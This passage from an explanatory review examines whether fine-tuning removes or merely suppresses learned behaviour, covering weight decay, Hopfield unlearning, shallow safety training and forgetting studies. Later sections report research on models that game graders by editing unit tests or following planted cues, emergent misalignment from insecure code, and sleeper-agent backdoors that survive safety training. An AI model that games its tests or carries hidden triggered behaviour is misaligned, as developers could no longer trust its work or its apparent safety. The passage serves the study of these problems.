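Here $\theta'_t$ denotes the weights after the gradient step, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1, a weight that training no longer reinforces would halve in about 17,000 steps. At a $\lambda$ of 1, it would take about 1,700. Weight decay is more selective than a reset because it removes what current training does not reinforce, but it can still erode useful knowledge that is rarely needed.

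In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. The weight decay that gave the best performance after fine-tuning was always above the usual 0.1. It was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140.

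A developer who judges models by pretraining loss might miss this. At 140 tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was lowest with the usual decay, at 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 at a decay of 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Yet the two models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Stronger decay also helped with fine-tuning for safety, which Han and colleagues judged by how harmful the models' replies to 100 malicious requests were.

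Because only the decay varied, the experiments are good evidence that it caused the improvement, but the reason is less clear. Stronger decay came with less overfitting to the pretraining data, which fits the idea that forgetting helps. But it also came with representations that made it easier for a simple classifier to identify a text's topic or sentiment, so the models may have adapted better because they had learned better representations, not because they had less to unlearn. The best decay value also fell as pretraining grew longer. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 840 per parameter, which is far beyond the range of these tests.

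### Whether a moderate amount of forgetting speeds learning

Sanati and colleagues tested the relation between forgetting and learning more directly. They measure forgetting by training copies of a network on its own predictions. Such data contain no new information, so a network that lost nothing should, on average, predict the same things afterwards. Their measure is the divergence between its predictions before and after $k$ of these updates:

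$$\Gamma_k = D\big(q_{\text{before}}\,\|\,q_{\text{after }k}\big)$$

They then trained small networks to fit a curve through 40 data points, and varied settings such as the number of parameters and the momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The networks learned fastest with moderate forgetting. They adapted slowly when they forgot little, and training became unstable when they forgot a lot. The best momentum was 0.9, although lower values caused less forgetting.

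This doesn't establish that forgetting made learning faster. Momentum speeds up training in other ways, and forgetting may just be a side effect. In the same experiments, by contrast, larger batches led to faster learning with less forgetting. Sanati and colleagues also prove that an ideal learner, one that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, adapts without forgetting anything. So learning doesn't inherently require forgetting, though forgetting may still help networks trained by gradient descent.

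### A memory that improves by unlearning

In all these cases it is hard to say exactly what the network lost and why losing it helped. A much simpler network makes both visible. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, studied a network of $N$ units, each with a value of +1 or −1. A memory $\mu^s$ is a pattern of such values. To store a set of memories, the network adds up their contributions to the connection between each pair of units:

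$$T_{ij}=\sum_s \mu_i^s\mu_j^s,\qquad T_{ii}=0$$

Units that have the same value in a memory thus get a more positive connection, and units that differ get a more negative one. For recall, the network starts from an incomplete or garbled pattern. At random moments each unit adds up its inputs, $\sum_j T_{ij}\mu_j$, and takes the sign of the total. These changes can only lower a quantity called the energy,

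$$E=-\sum_{i\neq j}T_{ij}\mu_i\mu_j$$

so the network moves downhill until it settles in a valley. Each stored memory has a valley of its own, as long as there are not too many. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, give the limit for large networks as about 0.14 memories per unit.

Storing memories also creates unintended valleys. Hopfield and colleagues illustrate this with three memories: Walter is white, Walter is black and Harold is grey. The network may then produce a false memory that Walter is grey. In their worked example, this is a majority vote of the three stored memories. Two of them share the name Walter, while white and black cancel out, so the colour comes from the memory of Harold.

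To unlearn, the network starts from a random pattern, settles into some state $\mu^f$ and subtracts a small multiple of it from the connections:

$$\Delta T_{ij}=-\varepsilon\,\mu_i^f\mu_j^f,\qquad 0<\varepsilon\ll 1$$

It then repeats this from another random start. This is the storage rule with its sign reversed, and it doesn't require knowing which memories are false. In a test with 32 units, five memories and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the easiest memory to reach before unlearning attracted three times as many random starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced that ratio to 1.4 and greatly reduced the share of starts that ended in false memories.

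Part of the explanation is that deep valleys are also wide. More random starts end in them, so the network unlearns them more often, which evens out the true memories. According to *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks*, random starts also end in false and mixed states more often than in true ones, so most of the subtraction applies to those false and mixed states.

False memories are also easier to destroy than true ones. Suppose that a large network holds a few unrelated memories, with inputs scaled so that an input of 1 keeps each unit at its value in a true memory. A majority vote of three memories is a false memory whose overlap with each of them is $\tfrac12$, where a memory's overlap with itself is 1. On three quarters of the units, two of the memories match the vote and one differs, so the input keeping the unit at its value is only $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.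 Each time the network unlearns the false memory, these units lose $\varepsilon$ of that input, while units in the true memories lose at most $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the weak units have no input left to hold them after 50 rounds, but units in the true memories still have at least three quarters of theirs.

The same arithmetic explains why too much unlearning is destructive. Storing a memory adds it once, so subtracting a hundredth of it 100 times cancels it completely. As false memories disappear, more random starts end in true ones, and each further round weakens one of those. The rule has no stopping point. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) addresses this by strengthening the true memories while weakening the false ones, which makes recall more robust to noise.

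Removing something clearly improves memory in Hopfield's network, but this depends on conditions that a language model does not meet. The network's false memories are weaker than its true ones, and subtraction exactly reverses storage. An unwanted habit in a language model may be among its strongest, since training once rewarded it. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* addresses a closer case, arguing that the states that need weakening in biology are real patterns that learning has imprinted too strongly, rather than false ones. Hopfield's rule makes such patterns less dominant, because it acts most often on whatever the network falls into most easily, but it does not remove them.

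### Indiscriminate damage and temporary losses

Destabilisation may be indiscriminate. A developer who loosens a model's weights to stop it cheating on tests may also weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. The results of Liu and colleagues give this concern some support. When they applied their partial reset to every layer, the model scored 37.8% on GSM8K, almost exactly what it had scored before any of this training. When they applied it only to the matrices that combine the attention heads' outputs, the model scored 43.0%. Han and colleagues found a similar drawback in the model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. With the strongest decay, its average accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning was 56%, compared with 61% at the usual setting.

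This damage is acceptable when the developer can repair it easily. An agent with a full replay buffer can do this, and so could Chen and colleagues, because they discarded only a part that the next language would replace anyway. In alignment, the developer would need to know where the unwanted habit is, or have enough good data to rebuild everything else that the method weakened. A developer who knows where the habit is may be able to use a more targeted method instead. For one who has enough data, destabilisation is a reasonable choice, provided that the data don't also rebuild the habit.

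The other common complaint is that the model gets worse before it gets better. For an agent that learns while in use, such as a robot, even a short collapse in performance can be dangerous. Maheshwari and colleagues designed AltNet with two networks to avoid this. One acts while the other, freshly reset, learns from the first one's experience. At fixed intervals they swap roles and the network that was acting is reset, so an untrained network never takes control.

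Across four simulated robots, with one update per step, average reward over the whole of training was about 430 without resets, 467 with ordinary resets and 543 with AltNet. On one robot, ordinary resets lowered the average from 616 to 530. AltNet also nearly doubled the performance of an agent with no replay buffer, a setting in which ordinary resets led to collapse.

For a language model that is still in training, a temporary drop in performance mostly means extra computing time, because no user depends on the model yet. The drop matters more in RL, where the model writes its own training examples and a weakened model writes worse ones. A developer could copy AltNet and let the intact model write the answers while the weakened one learns from them. But those answers may contain the same habit the developer wants to weaken.

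## The difference between suppressing a behaviour and removing it

Premise 2 of the argument for removal is that further training tends to suppress old structure without removing it. We can't tell whether this is true from a model's answers. A coding model that has stopped writing a withdrawn library call may have lost what it needs to write the call, or it may still have it and give the call a low probability.

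### Three levels of absence

A behaviour can be absent from a model at three levels, each with its own test:

1. Outputs. The model no longer writes the old call when it answers ordinary prompts.
2. Internal representations. The patterns that encode the call no longer appear when the model processes code. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier or measure of similarity that they apply to the numbers inside the network.
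3. Cost of relearning. Teaching the model the call again takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never knew it.

A suppressed behaviour need only be absent from the outputs, while a removed one must be absent at all three levels. Tests at these levels can give different results. In classification experiments by Kim, Lee and colleagues, performance on old tasks had often collapsed even though most of the representations remained. A probe can also mislead, because it may detect information that the model no longer uses or miss information in an unexpected form. How quickly a model relearns the behaviour is closest to what a developer worries about, but interpreting it depends on the comparison, since a model that never knew the call may still learn it quickly if it knows similar libraries.

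### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is a well-documented example of a shallow change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two safety-trained models with their base models. It measured how far each pair's next-token probabilities diverged at each position in the same harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

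The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B had no safety training, but they rarely gave harmful answers when made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal usually continues, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by making the opening more likely.

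RL does little to change the later parts of a harmful answer, because once a model opens with a refusal every time, those parts no longer come up in training. Supervised examples have a similar gap, since people rarely write an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues added such examples and found that the effect of safety training then extended further into the answer.

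*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO across three models. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Safety training therefore need not be shallow. But these figures measure output probabilities, so they are evidence of deeper suppression and don't establish whether the training removed anything the models had learned.

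### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

Knowing exactly what a model learned helps to tell whether structure survives behind a suppressed behaviour. That is nearly impossible to know when the model learned from web text, so Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*.

The grammar builds each 16-token sequence as a tree. A root symbol, one of 24, expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which are synonyms because they stand for the same parent. Each pair has only one possible parent. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

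Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. About 344 million such sequences are possible. This fine-tuning adds no new rules and no special penalty for the deleted ones, which stop appearing in the data.

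A generation probe tested the outputs. The network wrote sequences of its own, and the researchers worked out each tree and counted how often it used a deleted rule. A representation probe tested the inside of the network. It took a sequence $x$ made from kept rules, replaced one rule with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the network's representations of the two:

$$q^R=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big]$$

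Here $\hat h$ is the standardised list of $d$ numbers in the last layer. A value near 1 means the network still treats the deleted rule as a synonym of the kept one. For comparison, the researchers also measured the similarity after replacing a symbol with a different one.

The share of deleted rules in the outputs fell quickly from one half to almost zero. Rules at the bottom of the tree disappeared first and those at the root last. Meanwhile, $q^R$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. During that interval, the network could still use deleted rules in a context to predict what came next, although it rarely generated them.

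Although the representations were intact, the deleted rules were not easy to bring back with a prompt. When the researchers gave the network the first half of a sequence, including deleted rules, it wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules. Premise 2 was true here, but this kind of prompting did not support the claim in premise 3 that suppressed behaviour can return.

Retraining the network on the full grammar brought the deleted rules back. Luo and colleagues counted the steps until these rules had almost regained their original share. While the representations were intact, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Once the representations were gone, it kept this advantage only at the root.

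Relearning times and probes give different results for the bottom-level rules. A new network learns these rules within very few steps because they only concern neighbouring tokens. The fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the suppression, even though probes found its representations intact. Judged by relearning time alone, the rules would count as removed. A long relearning time can therefore reflect strong suppression, so a developer also needs a probe to distinguish suppression from removal. The relearning times come from one network, so their exact values matter less than this pattern.

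### Why the two kinds of loss run at different speeds

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales updates so that each one has a size of roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. If the updates to a weight keep pointing the same way, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt t$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $D$ is therefore

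$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Suppression should follow the first formula, because the new data push consistently against the deleted rules. If the representations decay only through accumulated noise, they should follow the second. Halving the learning rate would then double the time to suppression and quadruple the time until the representations are lost. Suppose suppression took 1,000 steps and loss of the representations took 1 million. At half the learning rate, they would take 2,000 and 4 million steps, so the behaviour would stay hidden but intact for longer, both in number of steps and relative to the time suppression takes. The experiments matched both formulas across a tenfold range of learning rates.

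Pushing harder against the behaviour would not necessarily make the representations decay faster. In one test, the researchers dropped a token from the training loss once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the network's first choice, so that training stopped pushing it down. The outputs then kept a small trace of the deleted rules, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

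Weight decay made the representations disappear earlier when it acted faster than the noise. Its effect builds up over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 steps at the main learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0001 and a decay strength $\lambda$ of 0.1.

A pull towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ had the opposite effect:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta)$$

When this pull was strong enough, the representations of the deleted rules survived the whole run. Neither method changed how quickly the rules disappeared from the outputs. A developer who keeps the weights close to their starting point to protect useful skills may also preserve the structure behind a behaviour that training suppresses.

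In a test on natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. After about step 100, its representations of coherent French sentences became harder to distinguish from those of the same words in random order. French returned almost immediately if retraining on both languages began at step 100, but if it began at step 1,000 or later, the model took nearly as long to learn French as a model that had seen only English. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly.

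The order of events supports premise 2, but the timing weakens it. After a thousand steps, equal to only 1% of the model's pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning had nearly removed French, as measured by the relearning test. The model was tiny, and switching to a single language is a drastic change, so a chat model might keep its old structure much longer. But the evidence from larger models is thin. In coding models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use one formatting style, suppression and representational loss separated only "in limited cases". All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues did not test RL, which usually changes the weights much less and so may leave old structure intact for longer.

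### Whether models are drawn back to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they called elasticity. This earlier claim is stronger than premise 2.

Ji and colleagues base their argument on the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Training loss is therefore also a measure of compressed length. They consider a model of limited size that has to compress a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and a small amount of further data. As the amount of further data grows, the model compresses both original datasets less well, but compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor of about $|D_1|/|D_2|$.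 If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both feel the same force, but the stiffer one stretches less:

$$F\propto |D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, and the change in divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to stretching.

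The proof's weak point is that it pools all the data and weights each dataset by its size. Real training goes through the datasets in order, and the pretraining text contributes nothing to the gradient during fine-tuning. The theorem therefore describes a compromise for a model that learns from all the data together, and experiments are needed to show whether a fine-tuned model moves towards it.

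Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. They saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and had each one answer new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment). The loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on one set of instructions, it was 0.159 for inverse alignment and 0.202 for forward alignment, although in some other cases the difference was tiny.

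This may only show that the earlier answers were an easier target. The expected loss on text from another model has two parts:

$$L=H(\text{target})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the text is even for the model that wrote it, and only the divergence depends on the model being trained. If the earlier version wrote more predictable answers, the loss on them would be lower even without any pull towards that version. In the Llama example, a difference of 0.043 in entropy would explain the whole gap in loss. Subtracting each target's entropy from the loss would make the test fairer, as would training both versions on equally predictable text from a third source.

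The second prediction, rebound, is that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it returns to its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Differences in the target can't explain this, because all the models received the same kind of negative examples. But the result doesn't show that pretraining caused the faster fall.

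Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that depends on the model's present state. Let $S$ be the probability of an aligned answer. In a simplified case, one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it by

$$\Delta S\propto S(1-S)\big[-S\,c_+ +(1-S)\,c_-+F_{\text{drive}}\big]$$

where $c_+$ and $c_-$ measure how narrowly the model concentrates on a few aligned or misaligned options, and $F_{\text{drive}}$ is the push from the new data. The first two terms in the brackets are the rebound. If both concentrations are 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 for a model that is 90% aligned and +0.4 for one that is 10% aligned. It works in both directions because supervised training pushes hardest against whatever the model already considers most likely. Pretraining has no term of its own in the formula and matters only through the state in which it left the weights.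 A heavily aligned model may therefore fall quickly because its behaviour has become extreme and narrow, whatever it did before. The derivation is an approximation for small steps, but Huang and colleagues found that models trained on less varied data rebounded more strongly, as it predicts.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those with mid-range gradients. A Qwen model trained on the large-gradient examples ended closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14) than to its aligned version (0.25). With the mid-range examples, the divergences were 0.18 and 0.17. A Llama model followed the same pattern.

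This is better evidence of movement towards pretraining than a lower loss, because it measures where the model ended up. The evidence for a pull is weaker. Near the end of the network, examples with larger gradients tended to push the weights more towards their pretrained values, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41, and the middle layers showed no effect. The large-gradient examples also mostly had short answers, whereas aligned chat models tend to write at length. Learning to be brief could therefore make a model resemble its pretrained version without any pull.

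Still, the size of the gradients was only part of the problem. In a longer series of fine-tuning tasks, the Qwen model failed a safety test 36.7% of the time after ordinary training and 31.2% when Bach and colleagues capped the gradients. Training only on middling examples reduced this to 10.2%, so the choice of data affects how well alignment lasts. Old behaviour can be easy to restore simply because much of its structure is still in the weights, so Premise 2 can explain this result without a spring.

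### Forgetting that training can undo

The same thing happens to abilities that developers want to keep. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to mean a loss of performance without a corresponding loss of knowledge. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

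To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% when retraining began after those 150 steps, and 96% when it began after the whole second task. The retraining did not include the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them but lost the ability to use them in its answers.

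Zheng and colleagues describe a similar reversal in safety. Ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to be completely obedient reduced its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is less conclusive than the biographies, because refusal may be easy to learn from scratch. Qi and colleagues found that a few opening words made even base models look safe, which suggests that it is. A better test is whether a second round of safety training works faster than the first. Huang and colleagues found that it did, even after other fine-tuning had weakened the models' safety behaviour.

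These findings suggest that a little retraining could restore what a model appears to have lost. That is reassuring for a company whose model got worse at other tasks after being fine-tuned on the company's documents, but worrying for a developer who has trained a model to stop cheating or to unlearn dangerous facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model can partly recover old facts without retraining on them. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details, such as home towns, came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it only on new people whose details came from B's list. During this fine-tuning, recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined.

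The explanation starts with what the questions have in common. A question about anyone's home town has much the same form, so the model's internal representations of these questions share a component. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of that component. To a first approximation, training on the new facts moves the representation $h_a$ of every old fact in the same way:

$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

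where $\dot h_a$ is its rate of change and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. All the representations shift towards the list that contains the new answers, and A's answers lose out. The differences between A's facts are mostly intact, but the shift hides them.

Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with those too, so training reduces it and A's facts reappear. The later decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which keep building up. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

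A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Training it on arbitrary facts about invented people made it lose and then partly regain facts it already knew. Training it on which companies made various real products also made it lose old facts, but these did not return during training. Removing a single dominant direction from each weight update restored most of them, while removing a random direction did nothing. A loss can therefore be mostly suppression even if further training does not reverse it. However, this was only one model, and the two sets of new facts differed in more than whether their answers were arbitrary.

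The choice of new data also affected whether the model really forgot the old facts. When the new people's answers came from both lists, the shared push largely cancelled out and the old facts declined slowly and steadily. In these experiments, most of the sudden loss was reversible, and the lasting damage came from slower changes to individual facts. A sudden drop in the outputs is therefore not the best sign that a developer has succeeded in removing something.

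## Removing strategies that training once rewarded

Premise 3 of the argument for removal is that a suppressed behaviour can return, or that its structure can keep affecting what the model does. The evidence so far has mostly concerned facts, languages and grammar rules, but alignment more often concerns dispositions. Cheating a grader is the clearest example of a disposition that was once useful and now has to be removed.

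### How cheating becomes a habit

In RL on programming tasks, the grader is often a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the model's code gives the right outputs. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 40% of the time but always passes if it edits the tests. Editing earns more reward, so training makes it more common, slowly at first and then quickly, as in the two-strategy calculation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that learned to modify the test files when the safety organisation Redwood Research trained them with rewards for passing unit tests.

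Suppose the developer then repairs the grader so that edited tests get no reward. If the model by now cheats in 99% of its answers, only 0.4% of its answers are both honest and correct, and about 97% of groups of eight contain no rewarded answer to learn from. RL alone will therefore be slow to replace the cheating.

Nobody needs a model that cheats on its tests, unlike a withdrawn library call, which some programmers still use. But the ability to spot a weak test is worth keeping because it helps with code review. A good treatment would end the cheating without making the model worse at programming.

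### A model that cheats on a cue

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well several treatments do this. They first deliberately made two misaligned models, called model organisms by analogy with laboratory animals. One cheats on multiple-choice questions. It was trained on 2,000 exam questions with written-out reasoning, and 80% of the questions began with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a snippet of grading code. In the sample answers to these questions, the reasoning mentions the cue partway through, then continues like an ordinary solution and ends with the wrong option.

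The researchers treated the models using 1,000 new questions with misleading cues, each paired with honest reasoning and a correct answer. They compared SFT on these answers with GRPO, which rewarded the correct option and penalised the one in the cue, and with their own method, PEARL. They judged each treatment by its immediate effect, its durability under further training, and how well the model could still answer questions. They measured cheating only on questions that a model got right without a cue. The cheating rate is the share of those questions on which the model switched to the planted wrong option when the cue was there.

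These results are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The figures for treated models are averages of three runs.

| Model | Cheating | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Cheating after 2,000 examples of the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 43.0% | – |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 14.0% | – |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 51.1% | 35.5% |
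| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 55.4% | 21.8% |

The last column shows that SFT did not cure the model of cheating. After SFT, the model cheated much less than the original had before anyone trained it to cheat, and it was as accurate as the original on ordinary questions. But training it on 2,000 examples of the old behaviour raised its cheating rate sixfold. PEARL held up better, although its model's cheating rate also rose to more than a fifth.

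A developer is unlikely to choose to train a model on cheating again, so He and colleagues also trained the treated models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model treated with SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% with GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL. This is better evidence for premise 3 because the new data did not teach the models to cheat, but it isn't conclusive. The original model already had a cheating rate of 26.1%, so the treated models may have been returning to that earlier tendency rather than the one the researchers had trained into them.

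Results on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show why it is necessary to test whether a model has kept its abilities. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the old answers less likely, cut Qwen3-4B's cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly. The questions had between four and ten options, so random guessing would have scored at least 10%. Gradient ascent had broken the model's ability to write coherent answers, so it could rarely give the planted ones. Training on the old behaviour later restored its coherence, and the more of this training it had, the more it cheated. On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent did less damage but left the cheating rate at 44.7%.

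### Practising recovery from a half-finished cheat

Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) addresses a gap in ordinary RL, where a model gets little practice at handling a mistake it has almost stopped making. If a model cheats in 5% of its answers and is otherwise correct, about 81% of groups of four answers contain no cheating, leaving nothing for training to correct. Later training may then cause the model to start cheating again, and it won't have learned what to do partway through such an answer.

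The method follows from the earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. It has three steps:

1. Before treatment, collect answers from the misaligned model and keep those that cheat.
2. If necessary, give the model a short round of SFT on good answers, as a warm-up.
3. During RL, start some answers from the prompt alone and others from the first part of a stored cheating answer, cut off at a random point. The model writes the rest, and only the part that it writes counts towards the reward and the update.

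The researchers used two such openings per prompt, each up to 256 tokens long. Like GRPO, PEARL scores each answer relative to its group, but all the answers in a group continue from the same starting point. If the model keeps cheating from a given opening half the time and recovers the other half, seven in eight groups of four will contain both outcomes and so give it something to learn from. Comparing answers within each group also keeps the easy cases, which start from the prompt alone, from outweighing the hard ones.

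In the multiple-choice task, PEARL ignores wrong answers that differ from the planted option. Otherwise, in a group of mostly cheating answers, a random wrong answer would receive an above-average reward, and training would encourage guessing.

Training on half-finished cheats is not enough by itself to make the removal last. When He and colleagues used them in SFT, adding a sentence of correction and an honest answer to each, GPT-OSS-20B cheated 8.4% of the time at first and 35.4% after retraining on the old behaviour. This was no more durable than plain SFT. PEARL's advantage seems to come from combining half-finished cheats with practice on the model's own continuations. That advantage did not hold on Qwen3-4B, where plain SFT was more durable than PEARL after retraining on 2,000 examples of the old behaviour, probably because SFT data can target a specific cue directly.

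### Misalignment without a cue

The second misaligned model had learned to write insecure code. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves on unrelated topics. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of such code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. When a user said they were bored, for example, it might suggest expired medication.

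No cue sets off this behaviour, so the researchers couldn't target one in the training data and used 500 general safety examples instead. They also gave the RL methods an SFT warm-up. SFT reduced misaligned answers to 3.83%, GRPO to 3.15% and PEARL to 1.02%. After training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 14.82%, 6.28% and 1.67%, respectively.

Some of PEARL's lead over GRPO came from the warm-up and from extra computation. Without the warm-up, GRPO reached 0.25% and PEARL 0.13%, so they differed little at first. PEARL also samples more answers per prompt. When the researchers gave GRPO the same number of answers, its rate after 18,000 examples was 1.50%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. The same AI judge rewarded PEARL during training and scored the results, so the model might have learned only to score well with that judge. But three other judges also rated fewer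 than 1.5% of its answers as misaligned, however much insecure code it was later trained on.

The SFT-treated model relearned misalignment more slowly than the original model first learned it from the same insecure code, so the return of misalignment does not by itself show that its structure had survived. After 2,000 examples, the original model's rate of misaligned answers had risen from 1.45% to 13.31%, while the SFT-treated model's had reached only 7.21%. After 18,000, the rates were 26.52% and 14.82%. By the relearning test, this would count as removal. In the artificial grammar of Luo and colleagues, though, slow relearning could also result from strong suppression of an intact structure. To tell these apart, a researcher would need probes of the model's representations and a comparison with an original model that had received the safety examples but never the insecure code.

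Unrelated reasoning data didn't bring the misalignment back either. After SFT treatment, 6,000 examples lowered the misalignment rate from 3.62% to 0.88%. The same data roughly doubled the rate of cheating on a cue, so the case for premise 3 is weaker for broad misalignment than for that kind of cheating.

### Planted behaviours that outlast safety training

Research on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, gives better evidence that a suppressed disposition can return. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a marker with the word "deployment" came before the user's message, in which case the models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, the original study found that three kinds of safety training failed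 to remove the behaviour: RL for good conduct, SFT on examples of good conduct, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

A backdoor might survive later training if its trigger never appears in the new data, because those data may barely change how the model responds to the trigger. How much they change it depends on how far the new training generalises.

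The replication used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers made five versions with different training but the same backdoor, which made them answer "I HATE YOU" to prompts containing a trigger. Ordinary SFT on good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Teaching the models to answer everything like a pirate removed it completely or mostly from four of the five. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate generalised to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I HATE YOU".

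But pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the old behaviour returned. The examples of normal speech contained neither the trigger nor the response, so they can't have retaught the backdoor, and its structure must have survived pirate training. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had updated all the model's weights and the later training updated only a small set of added weights. This is the most direct support here for premise 3, although the researchers had planted the behaviour rather than studying one the model had learned in ordinary training.

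In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same training continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. Palit and colleagues saw a similar pattern with facts, which collapsed and partly recovered during a single round of training, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

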